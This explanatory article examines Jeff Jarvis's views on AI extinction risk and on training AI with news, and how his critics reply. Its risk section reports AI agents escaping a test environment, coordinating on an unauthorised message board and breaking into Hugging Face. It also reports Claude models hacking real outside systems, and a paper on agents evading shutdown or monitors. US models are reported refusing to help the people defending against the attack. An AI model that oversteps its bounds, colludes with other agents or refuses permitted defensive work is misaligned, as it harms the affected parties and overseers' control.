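# Criticisms of Jeff Jarvis's views on AI, and his replies

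## Who Jeff Jarvis is and what he says about AI

Jeff Jarvis (born 1954) is an American journalist, author and former journalism professor who writes about the press, the internet and artificial intelligence. He rejects warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which puts him at odds with people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. He also defends the use of published news to train AI models, a position that sets him against copyright advocates and news publishers, and so against much of the industry he comes from.

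### Career and books

Jarvis began in 1972 as the only journalist at a local weekly in Illinois. He then worked at the Chicago Tribune and the San Francisco Examiner, and became a television critic for People and later for TV Guide. While at People he proposed a magazine of tough entertainment reviews, which became Entertainment Weekly. He was its managing editor when it launched in February 1990 and left that June, over what a spokesman called creative differences with senior management. He also worked as Sunday editor of the New York Daily News and, until 2005, ran the online arm of the publisher Advance Publications.

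In 2005 he joined the journalism school of the City University of New York (CUNY), where he directed a centre for entrepreneurial journalism and is now emeritus. An audiobook seller's author page, *jeff jarvis*, also lists a visiting professorship at Stony Brook University and a fellowship at Montclair State University's Center for Cooperative Media.

His early books were friendly to technology companies and life online. *What Would Google Do?* (2009) advised businesses to study Google's methods, and *Public Parts* (2011) defended sharing one's life on the internet. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) is a history of print that looks for lessons in how society entered the age of print, now that it is leaving it. *The Web We Weave* (2024) defends the internet against the moguls who own much of it and alarm in the press. His latest, *Hot Type* (2026), is about the Linotype typesetting machine.

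Jarvis blogs at BuzzMachine and talks about AI every week on two podcasts. One is *AI Inside*, which he hosts with the technology journalist Jason Howell. The other, *Intelligent Machines*, was called *This Week in Google* until early 2025, when its host, Leo Laporte, decided that AI had become the bigger story, as he recalls in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). Guests have included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to match human experts in every field by 2029. Jarvis asked him whether he had a definition of intelligence at all.

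### Four claims

In an interview with the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, Jarvis argued from the history of print that nobody can yet know what AI will become. Gutenberg only wanted to automate the work of scribes, and for about fifty years printed books still looked much like manuscripts, without page numbers or title pages. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper came around 1600. Jarvis sees AI as continuous with the internet, and the commercial web browser is about a third of a century old, which puts the present at roughly 1480 in the history of print. He grants that history does not repeat itself, so the dates illustrate his point but do not show how fast AI will develop. He still bases policy advice on them. When the US Copyright Office asked for comments on AI in 2023, he urged it in *Copyright and AI and journalism* to keep studying and not to rush. He has also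 used the example of the printing press to argue against guardrails, the restrictions that developers build into AI systems to stop harmful uses or behaviour.

Jarvis considers press alarm about AI a moral panic, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence and often amplified by the press. In *Gibberish from the machine*, an essay for the German magazine Stern, he grouped it with earlier panics over films, television, comic books, rock lyrics and video games. He also argued that journalists cover AI with hostility because they see it as a competitor, since a machine that produces credible prose in seconds takes away what made writers special. But reporters with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. The essay also offers thin evidence that the alarm is disproportionate. Jarvis cites a 2020 study which found that no age group in the United States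 spent more than a minute a day, on average, with fake news. That study predates ChatGPT and concerns disinformation, so it has little bearing on most of what people fear from AI.

Jarvis also wants scholars outside engineering to have far more say. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, a World Economic Forum article drawn from the Radio Davos interview, he calls for ethics, anthropology, sociology, psychology and history to be part of the discussion, because he thinks the danger lies in what people do with the technology. He asks for these disciplines to be included, not for them to control the engineers. In 2026 he acted on this view by announcing that he would edit *Intelligence: AI and Humanity*, a series of non-technical books from Bloomsbury Academic. Its first three authors are not AI boosters. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of algorithms, asks what intelligence is. Charlton McIlwain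 of New York University examines whether Black Americans could use AI to overcome years of technological oppression, and Matthew Kirschenbaum of the University of Virginia warns of a "Textpocalypse" that will permanently change people's relationship with text.

Jarvis has hurt his standing with publishers most by claiming that published knowledge should stay open to both people and machines. His post *Journalism and AI* centers on whether AI should have the same right as journalists to read, to learn and to use information once it is known. He concedes that a machine's "right" is a metaphor, and that the companies and people building the models would be the ones to benefit. But he worries about the public, and told the Copyright Office that if developers may train only on free material, authoritative reporting will stay with those who can pay for it and public discourse will be left with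 free misinformation. He also wants the models to be open. In ConnectSafely's podcast interview *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics* (2024), he opposed European proposals to restrict open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt, because he thought such rules would leave the field to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

In American law this last claim depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

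- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount used, and how substantial a part of the whole work it is
- the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

No single fair use factor settles a case. Under the first, courts are more likely to favor a "transformative" use, one that adds a new purpose or character to the original. Jarvis, who says he is not a lawyer, told the Copyright Office that he found it hard to see how learning from text and images to make transformative works could fall outside fair use. That argument concerns the first factor. He said little about the fourth, market harm, which matters most to a publisher who fears losing readers to a chatbot.

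### His warning to newsrooms

Jarvis's advice to editors is more cautious about AI than these four claims might suggest. He bases it on the case of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer.

Schwartz represented a man who said an airline's snack cart had injured his knee. He asked ChatGPT for precedents on technical questions of international treaties and bankruptcy and received more than half a dozen, which his firm put into a brief in federal court. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Schwartz's side to produce them. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the answer yes. He then asked for the full texts and sent what he received to the court. Castel called the result gibberish, summoned the lawyers to explain themselves and fined them.

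Jarvis attended that hearing in 2023. He says it is wrong to say that ChatGPT lied or "hallucinated", because a language model has no conception of truth and only predicts which word is likely to come next. He blamed the lawyers, who had ignored warnings and checked nothing.

From this he concluded that the press should not use language models to write news, except in well-proven uses such as turning structured financial reports into basic stories, and should check even those stories before release. CNET and G/O Media had already published AI-written material with factual errors, and the newspaper chain Gannett had switched off a system whose sports reports described a football game as "a close encounter of the athletic kind". Jarvis gave Microsoft and Google the same advice about connecting language models to their search engines.

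The Schwartz case involved an early version of ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of how often the systems of late 2026 invent sources. But part of Jarvis's warning does not depend on error rates. He thinks editors use these tools because they believe their job is to produce as much content as possible, for clicks and advertising pennies, and a more accurate machine would only make that easier. He does recommend AI in journalism for translation, for organising and questioning a reporter's own research (he tested Google's NotebookLM for this), and for helping people who find writing intimidating to tell their own stories.

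Jarvis also criticizes AI companies. After testifying on AI and journalism to a US Senate subcommittee in January 2024, he wrote in *In the echo chamber* that they had rushed their services to market without enough research into harm and had misled users about what the products could do. This is slightly at odds with his view that users are generally responsible for false output. He admitted to ConnectSafely that he had been too optimistic about the internet and had failed to see the bad things that could happen.

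### TESCREAL, and whether his view has moved

Much of what Jarvis says about the leaders of AI companies comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that, they say, shaped both the pursuit and the fear of superhuman AI. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology
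- extropianism, an early branch of it that hoped to escape the limits of the body
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a point at which machine intelligence surpasses the human kind and transforms life
- cosmism, which looks to the settlement of space
- rationalism, here a community devoted to reasoning better
- effective altruism, the attempt to calculate how to do the most good
- longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today

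In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) recalls being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres has since broken with it and argues that it helped launch the race to build superintelligence.

In March 2024, Jarvis told ConnectSafely that longtermists feel a greater duty to an astronomical number of possible future people than to the living, and think they are the right ones to decide for those future people. He said the worst thing they could do to that future is destroy humankind, and that they believe their tools are powerful enough to do it. Jarvis saw ego and a bid for wealth in this. He also saw marketing, because an executive who says a product could end the world is also saying how powerful it is and who should be trusted with it. He argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as fraud, bias, environmental damage and the treatment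 of low-paid workers in poor countries.

Jarvis repeated this view more sharply in 2026. In *Rethinking intelligence* he called artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine that matches or surpasses people in every area, "BS for short". He was recommending a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three co-authors, who argue that human intelligence is not general either, since each person is good at some things and incompetent at others. They also argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a finite set of tasks. Jarvis liked the implication that the makers of a specialised system can make it safer by limiting its function and so its power. The energy argument is a reason to prefer specialised systems, but it does not show that nobody can build a broad one, or that the companies trying to will stop.

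In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, describes a week of questions from worried people who rarely talk about AI. Two months later the magazine Politico ran a headline crediting "AI doomers" with success in the US midterm elections. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, replied that the winners were safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates, not doomers. He called doomers "the bad guys" and kept the word for "AI cultists" who claim that their own technology could doom humankind and that they should therefore have unfettered control of it.

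His analysis is the same as in 2024, including the astronomical count of future people, but his tone is harsher. He now connects what he had called "somewhat loony philosophies" to eugenics. He also speaks more warmly of public opposition to AI companies than one might expect from a critic of technology panics.

His complaint about the press has also shifted. In 2023 he found coverage of technology too hostile, but in the glossary he finds coverage of AI too credulous, because reporters adopt the companies' meanings of words like "safety". The two complaints are compatible if, as he believes, stories of doom serve the companies. He still makes the older complaint. In a July 2026 post on Google's *Jeff Jarvis* profile page, he mocks an article about breaking an addiction to algorithms as "digital Calvinism". He also criticizes newspapers on subjects other than AI. In *A day in the life of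 the #BrokenTimes*, Jarvis (2026) faults The New York Times for its election coverage and says he wants to make the paper better.

### What his critics want

News publishers and copyright advocates want AI companies to obtain licences and pay for the work they use. Many publishers also support news payment laws, which make large online platforms pay them for linking to or accessing their work. Jarvis opposed both in his Senate testimony. Some critics also accuse him of siding with technology companies that have given him funding and commissions.

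People who take catastrophic risk seriously want governments to constrain the development of AI itself. Some, such as the campaigners Connor Leahy and Nate Soares in the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025), argue for a global halt to the AI race. Others would accept continued development under binding safety rules and outside testing. Jarvis defines a doomer as someone who predicts catastrophe in order to be left in charge. This does not describe Leahy or Soares, because a halt would take control away from the companies. It also does not describe the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Jarvis calls the movement's "primary prophet" in his glossary. By Jarvis's own account, Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until people are ready for it.

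## The charge that he dismisses catastrophic risk

Jarvis's definition of a doomer is also a poor fit for the 25 researchers he attacked in *Demote the doomsters*, posted on BuzzMachine some time between 20 May and 25 June 2024. The post (Jarvis, 2024) criticizes *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) whose final version was published in Science on 20 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind modern AI, so Jarvis could not dismiss them as outsiders. His post is short and angry, but it contains arguments.

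Most objections to those arguments respond to a position that many critics of AI companies share, rather than to Jarvis by name. One technology commentator, who was not a campaigner on AI risk, did answer him directly on a podcast in July 2026.

### What the Science paper warns of and proposes

Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that pursue goals and act in the world on their own, which AI companies are working to build. Developers train such systems with a reward signal, a score that stands in for what the developers want. The score usually leaves something out, so a system can learn to score well without doing what they intended. Training also cannot cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new setting.

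A capable enough system of this kind might gain people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to other servers to avoid a shutdown, or exploit flaws in the software behind banks and armies. Bengio and colleagues also describe a danger that doesn't depend on AI scheming: companies and governments under competitive pressure may hand decisions to AI because human checking costs too much. The worst outcome they name is human extinction. They put no probability on it and say they do not know how long the missing capabilities will take to develop.

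They ask technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors access to the most powerful models from the start of development. Developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. They also want governments to be ready to halt development of exceptionally dangerous systems, but to avoid undue bureaucracy for small and predictable models.

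Jarvis called this a mix of moral panic and technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines how society develops. He saw determinism in the hope that engineers can "align" AI with human values, as if technology would solve the problems technology causes. This describes the paper poorly, because Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and they devote much of the paper to laws and institutions. Jarvis also repeated his call to bring in other disciplines, but Bengio's co-authors already include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose name Jarvis responded to with a question mark, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

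### Guardrails and liability

Jarvis calls AI a general machine, his term for a tool that people can put to uses its makers cannot foresee. He argues that the search for failsafe guardrails is futile because nobody can list every harmful request in advance. He points out that Gutenberg could not have designed movable type to prevent its use for propaganda or witch hunts.

Jarvis is right that no guardrail will be perfect. Bengio and colleagues agree, writing that some people will inevitably misuse AI and that tests cannot reliably rule out dangerous capabilities. But they want safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Jarvis's argument does not show that this is futile. A safeguard that stops nine attacks in ten prevents a lot of harm. His argument is stronger where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because stopping most attacks is then not enough. But that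 is a reason to worry more about machines that could enable such an attack, and he does not draw that conclusion.

On 22 July 2026, Jarvis and the commentator Nate B. Jones discussed a breach by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript*, 2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jarvis said that guardrails had failed in two different ways. First, OpenAI had not anticipated all the guardrails it needed. Then, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their guardrails made them refuse, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model that had almost none.

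The refusals are good evidence that guardrails can hurt defenders. They also suggest that restrictions on one company's model do little against an attacker who can choose another, which is a stronger version of Jarvis's argument that he did not spell out. He did ask Jones whether guardrails matter at all on an open model that people run on their own machines, since users can remove them. Jones said that such users could retrain the model to behave differently. His answer is awkward for Jarvis, who opposes restrictions on open models, because if guardrails are so easy to remove, people who fear misuse have more reason to restrict the release of the model itself.

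Jones thought the remedy was to have a second model with a different goal check the first one's work, as an editor checks a writer. Jarvis asked why models do not come with such checks built in. The question is surprising because he thinks the search for guardrails is futile, and it suggests that he objects more to the promise of perfection than to safeguards themselves.

OpenAI's own account of the attack also supports the use of imperfect safeguards. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI said monitors reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. The company was not running these monitors during the tests. Its claim about the alert is only an estimate, but a day's warning could have been enough to prevent the breach.

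Jarvis also uses the history of print to decide who should be liable when AI causes harm. Authorities first punished printers for what they printed, then booksellers, and eventually authors. At the Senate hearing in January 2024, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked who should be liable for AI-generated content. Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024) reports that Jarvis said the application or the user should be, not the model. He added that if a platform such as Meta itself used AI to create defamatory content, it would be liable as the creator.

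Jarvis's *In the echo chamber* allowed that Google might be responsible if it had misled people by placing its chatbot next to its search engine. His example was Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who had used false case citations from the chatbot. But Jarvis thought responsibility generally lies with a user who asks for something bad or fails to check the result.

In *Demote the doomsters*, Jarvis says the Science paper would make developers responsible for everything anyone could ever do with their models. This is wrong, because Bengio and colleagues limit liability to harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent. That limit is looser than it first sounds, since it includes harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour its makers cannot predict. He also fears liability would favour rich companies, which can afford the insurance. This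 is a fair worry about small developers, though the paper directs the most pressing scrutiny at the few most powerful systems.

His rule is easy to apply in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both built the model and was using it. It would be harder to apply if a customer gave an agent an innocent task and the agent broke into another company's systems to complete it. The customer would not have asked for the break-in and might have had no chance to prevent it.

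### Human misuse and machines that act

Jarvis complains that the Science paper concentrates on the technology instead of on how people use it. He says the internet's problems have everything to do with human misuse. But Bengio and colleagues compare AI to computer worms, which can spread and avoid detection without further instructions. For agents, this seems a better comparison than a printing press, which needs somebody to choose the text, set the type and work it.

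The incidents of 2026 count against Jarvis here. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to MINT Research's summary, the agents were looking for information about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. No person had told them to attack. The journalist Ezra Klein, interviewing the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, remarked that the agents had never asked anyone at the company whether it wanted them to coordinate like this (*Fragments*, 2026).

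The details warrant some caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company let them examine only the attack itself, not the agents' earlier efforts to break out of the test environment and hack across OpenAI's network.

Anthropic reported similar behaviour by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

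Jarvis's comments of 22 July came before both reports, so any reply from him to them is hypothetical. He could say that people made the decisive mistakes. OpenAI deliberately tested its models with few restrictions, trusted its containment and left the monitors off. Anthropic got its configuration wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related argument in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), where she calls the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem.

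This is convincing as an argument about blame. But Jarvis has malign users in mind rather than careless developers, and educating users would not have prevented either set of incidents. Bengio and colleagues had warned specifically that well-meaning developers might build systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

Jarvis seemed to recognise the mechanism. He joked on the podcast that OpenAI had told the model to make paperclips and it had. The joke alludes to a thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine given the harmless goal of making paperclips destroys humanity to achieve it. Jones replied that the agents had stuck to their assigned goal and had not picked a target outside it, such as a nuclear power plant. He was right that this was far from a doomsday scenario. The incidents show agents acting against the wishes of the people running them, but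 they don't show that the agents could defeat a determined effort to stop them.

Jarvis agrees with Yann LeCun, whose view he summarises in *Rethinking intelligence*, that people can stop even intelligent machines because they have plugs to pull. That helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and is willing to pull the plug. Fortune reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, commentators asked why OpenAI had not shut down the test when it discovered the message board.

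Jarvis also objects, from media theory, that people who expect AI to win human trust and influence decision-makers are repeating two old errors about the media. One is the "hypodermic" theory, which treats the public as passive recipients of whatever the media inject. The other is the third-person effect, people's tendency to think others are more easily influenced than they are. He calls AI's supposed power over people mystical. But in his own favourite cautionary tale, the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real and believed the answer. If a program with no conception of truth could mislead a lawyer by accident, a more capable one would not need mystical powers to do so.

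Another weakness of the comparison with print is that it depends on having time to learn from harm. In *Gibberish from the machine*, Jarvis tells of Niccolò Perotti, a scholar who in 1470 was so offended by a bad translation of Pliny that he asked the Pope to appoint a censor for printed books. Jarvis thinks Perotti was anticipating editors and publishers, who gave print its authority over the following centuries. One could argue in Jarvis's defence that AI will acquire similar institutions, but Europe survived the harm that early print did and had centuries to learn from it, which would be impossible after extinction.

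An important difference between the two sides is how much evidence they want before acting. In *Journalism and AI*, Jarvis proposed a Hippocratic oath for the internet, under which governments would base decisions affecting internet rights on rational proof of harm. He meant the book behind this proposal to apply to AI by extension. Bengio and colleagues think that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, and they put the burden of proof on developers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, adds that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

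Governments that wait for proof that AI can cause extinction will act too late, but if any conceivable catastrophe is enough reason to act, they could justify almost any restriction, so the probability of catastrophe still matters. Jarvis's reading of history does not help him show that this probability is low. In *Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists*, a 2026 post about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he wrote that Gutenberg did not foresee the Reformation and could not have controlled it. By the same reasoning, if the makers of a general machine cannot foresee its consequences, its critics cannot rule out terrible ones.

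### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Jarvis says that the Science paper "glosses over" the harms AI already does. He lists much the same harms as in his ConnectSafely interview, adds people's tendency to treat machines as human, and credits the *Stochastic Parrots* paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Other scholars share his complaint. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists accuse technology leaders of monopolising the debate with distant disasters.

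The complaint about the paper is partly fair. Bengio and colleagues don't mention the workers who clean training data or the environmental harm from running AI. But they do mention discrimination, misinformation, surveillance and inequality, and they write that addressing present harms and preparing for future ones is not a matter of "either/or". Several of their proposals, including incident reporting and outside audits, would also help with present harms.

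In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments (their hypotheses and methods were fixed in advance) with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different kinds of risk.

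Headlines about catastrophe increased participants' worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

This is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence against Jarvis, who is mostly complaining about reporters and lawmakers. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so one subject may displace another even if the public can worry about both. To test that, researchers would have to track coverage, spending or legislation over time. The agent incidents also make the division between present and future harms less useful. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company in 2026 and was also a small example of the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues had warned about.

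### Beliefs and motives

Jarvis's remaining argument is about the people who give the warnings. In *Demote the doomsters* he describes OpenAI as a company of true believers, and says that the Science paper appears to adopt the same presumptions uncritically. He traces these presumptions to the TESCREAL movements, which Gebru and Torres criticised at length in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). He also repeats his charge that ego and money motivate the warnings.

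Even if Jarvis is right about where the fear came from, it could still be correct. Researchers can test the claim that reward signals fail to capture what developers want, whatever its history. Motives do matter when the evidence is someone's word. Part of the public case for catastrophic AI risk is that many experts believe in it, and it is reasonable to ask what those experts stand to gain. *Taking control* (2023) cites a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included leading researchers and the heads of the three main AI companies. Jarvis's suspicion is most plausible for those executives.

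A business motive is much less plausible for Hinton, who left Google to warn about the danger, or for Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic. Some of the Science paper's authors did have business interests. Its acknowledgements list two company co-founders, a company president and an adviser to Google DeepMind, and another author joined Google DeepMind after finishing the manuscript. Yet the paper calls for audits, liability and powers to halt development, all of which would cost AI companies money or reduce their control. Jarvis could reply that large companies can bear costs that smaller rivals cannot. That may be a reason to write the rules carefully, but it does not explain why a company would want to let a government shut down its projects.

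People who hold TESCREAL beliefs do not always fear AI, either. Ray Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known believer in the singularity, expects people to merge with AI in the 2030s and 2040s. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), he calls AI's threats "real and serious" but says he is optimistic that people can avoid them.

The suspicion that the warnings are marketing came up again when Jarvis and Jones discussed the Hugging Face attack. Jarvis said that OpenAI had bragged about it instead of confessing. His co-host, Leo Laporte, asked how much of the story was hype. According to the TWiT transcript, Jones said he understood why people ask, because Anthropic had presented its Mythos model as frighteningly powerful a few months earlier. But he thought this went badly for Anthropic, which lost control of the launch and had to withdraw Fable, a related model, for a time. By the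 time Fable returned, competitors had caught up. Jones thought that OpenAI had not meant the attack to happen and was presenting it as favorably as it could.

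## The dispute over paying for news used to train AI

AI companies have copied news without paying for it, and publishers object to Jarvis's defence of this. On 10 January 2024, two weeks after The New York Times sued OpenAI, he testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and journalism. The other witnesses were Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 publishers, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine company Condé Nast, and Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters. All three wanted AI companies to license the news they use, as did the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley. According to The Decoder's *Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says we need to rethink copyright*, Blumenthal called payment "morally right" and "legally required".

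Jarvis recalls in *In the echo chamber* that he went in as "the odd man out" and had little chance to disagree, because witnesses speak only when spoken to. The other witnesses' written statements don't mention him, but they argue against the AI companies, whose arguments overlap with his.

News reports disagree about who called the training data "stolen goods". The Decoder credits Coffey, while CNN's *Media executives urge Congress to enact legislation* credits Lynch. The written testimony supports CNN. In his statement, which InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies* prints in full, Lynch says that AI tools "have been built with stolen goods", and he repeated the phrase in his written answers to senators. The phrase does not appear in Coffey (2024), *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, though she too accuses developers of taking publishers' work without consent. Calling the data stolen also prejudges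 a question the courts still have to decide, since copying that qualifies as fair use is lawful.

### Scissors editors and radio

The Times claims in its lawsuit that strong copyright has protected newsgathering since the nation's founding. Jarvis replied that the first US copyright statute, the Copyright Act of 1790, covered only maps, charts and books, and that newspapers were not added until 1909. Meanwhile, the Post Office Act of 1792 let newspapers send one another copies for free, and "scissors editors" cut out stories to reprint. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, Jarvis (2024) describes this as deliberate policy, meant to create a network for news.

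This is a good reply to the Times's version of history, but it does little to help AI companies' case. Copyright law has covered newspapers for more than a century, and courts have to apply the present law. In the old exchange, an editor who clipped from other papers could also expect them to clip from his, whereas an AI company that copies a newspaper's archive sends nothing back. Jarvis told the Copyright Office that publishers in those days were irritated only by a missing credit, and news organizations today complain about that too. LeGeyt (2024), in *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt*, describes a Missouri television station whose stories and graphics kept appearing in an AI news app, often without any mention of the station.

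Jarvis then turned to radio. In 1933 newspaper publishers pressed broadcasters into the Biltmore Agreement by threatening to stop printing programme listings. The agreement limited radio to two news updates a day, without advertising, and made stations buy their news from the newspapers' wire services. Commentators had to wait twelve hours before discussing an event. Publishers said radio was stealing their content and endangering democracy, and Jarvis sees the same rhetoric in the Times's suit. Radio still takes its news from newspapers, he says, and society is better informed for it. The comparison was awkward for LeGeyt, who was speaking for the successors of the stations that newspapers had accused of theft.

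The story is a reason to be sceptical when publishers accuse a new competitor of theft, but it is weaker as a legal comparison. Copyright protects a writer's expression and leaves the facts free, so a radio station may retell a newspaper's scoop in its own words but may not broadcast the whole article. The publishers complain that AI companies copy the words. Broadcasters also have a long history of licensing. According to Akin Gump, LeGeyt told Senator Mazie Hirono that local stations have always negotiated licences with cable and satellite companies, and that he saw no reason why licensing for AI should be too complicated.

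### Whether training is learning

Jarvis argues that AI should be as free as journalists are to learn from published work, because journalists reuse one another's information every day, usually without paying. *In the echo chamber* gives the example of a model learning how the words "White" and "House" relate to each other, which he considers fair and transformative.

Lynch (2024), in *Questions for the Record*, calls the comparison between how models and people learn "a false analogy". He says that models are in effect "mashing up copies at enormous scale and speed", and that a person who did that for profit would also need a licence. He also told senators that chatbots had repeated work from several Condé Nast magazines word for word or with slight changes.

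Jarvis concedes that the "right" is a metaphor and explains that claiming a right to learn for Google or Meta would have opened "a whole can of PR worms". But the metaphor also obscures a legal difference. A journalist can read an article without copying it, while a company has to copy it to train a model. Because copyright restricts copying but not reading, only the company needs a fair use defence to learn from the article.

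Another difficulty comes from Jarvis's own view that language models only predict words. If so, a model takes patterns in an article's wording rather than the facts a reporter would take, and copyright protects wording. This helps the publishers only somewhat, because most of the patterns a model picks up from any one article, such as "House" often following "White", belong to the language in general and nobody owns them.

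Lynch, too, overstates his case when he says that AI tools keep "complete copies" of the works they train on. A company may keep its training files, but the model itself is a very large set of numbers and can reproduce only the passages it has memorised. Jarvis accuses Lynch of having "cleverly conflated training and output", which is a little unfair because Lynch openly asked for licences for both. Still, most of Lynch's evidence is about output, and evidence that one chatbot repeats articles does not show that it would be wrong to train another that never does.

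### Licences and who could afford them

In 2023 the Copyright Office asked about compulsory licensing, under which owners must allow a use on terms set by law. Jarvis told the Office that the idea frightened him. He thought it would protect the largest companies by raising the cost of entry for new companies and open-source projects. He also fears that a duty to license every use would "eviscerate" fair use, which journalists depend on.

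None of the publishers' witnesses asked for such a compulsory scheme. Coffey wanted voluntary deals, including collective ones, and opposed turning first to government regulation of licensing markets. Lynch wanted Congress to declare that commercial AI use is not fair use and then leave prices to the market. He pointed to ASCAP and BMI, which license songs for many owners at once, and to his experience running the music service Pandora. These examples are a good answer to the claim that licensing is impractical, but they do not address Jarvis's worry about small developers, who could find a market price as hard to pay as an official one.

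Jarvis also says publishers can already opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. Lynch answered that opting out comes too late for models already trained on their work. He added that a publisher could leave Google's AI search only by leaving Google search altogether and losing much of its traffic.

A market has formed since then, but not the one Lynch hoped for. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports that the buyers set the terms. Data brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business on reselling scraped content, and very little of that money reaches newsrooms. So the work has a price, and Lynch could say that publishers will remain weak until the law requires a licence.

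Masnick shares Jarvis's concern for journalists. In *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, Masnick (2026) argues that the Times's legal theories would expose the Times itself to liability for basic reporting, and that a ruling against training would also endanger search engines, book scanning and text-mining research. The danger seems real for researchers, who often copy whole archives to analyse them, but smaller for reporters, who seldom need fair use to retell the facts of a rival's story.

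Jarvis's alternative to copyright is "creditright", an idea that came out of a World Economic Forum project he led in 2012. People would have a right to credit for inspiring, making, remixing or promoting a work, and might also be paid. He offers the idea as a way to start discussion and says he has not fully thought it through. Creditright would meet LeGeyt's complaint about missing attribution, but it would be hard to apply to training because developers cannot easily tell which of millions of articles shaped a particular sentence of a model's output.

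Jarvis is more practical about Norway, where the media company Schibsted asked publishers to contribute their work to a Norwegian-language model. Schibsted says the response was overwhelmingly positive. Universities joined the research, and individual companies could opt out. Jarvis accepts that the participants will have to settle "fair shares of value" once the project becomes commercial. He therefore accepts some payment for training and objects only to a law that requires it for everything.

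### One investigation, three uses

According to LeGeyt's statement, someone asked a well-known AI system for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, and it produced stories copied almost word for word from the website of the local station WTAP. Suppose a station like this one spends three months discovering that county officials hid the results of water tests, then publishes the story free online.

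Jarvis would let an AI company copy a station's news story without payment, along with millions of others, to train a model. The publishers would require a licence even if no user ever saw a line of the story. A fair price is difficult to set because the station loses little from this use alone, and the model would be hardly any worse without the story.

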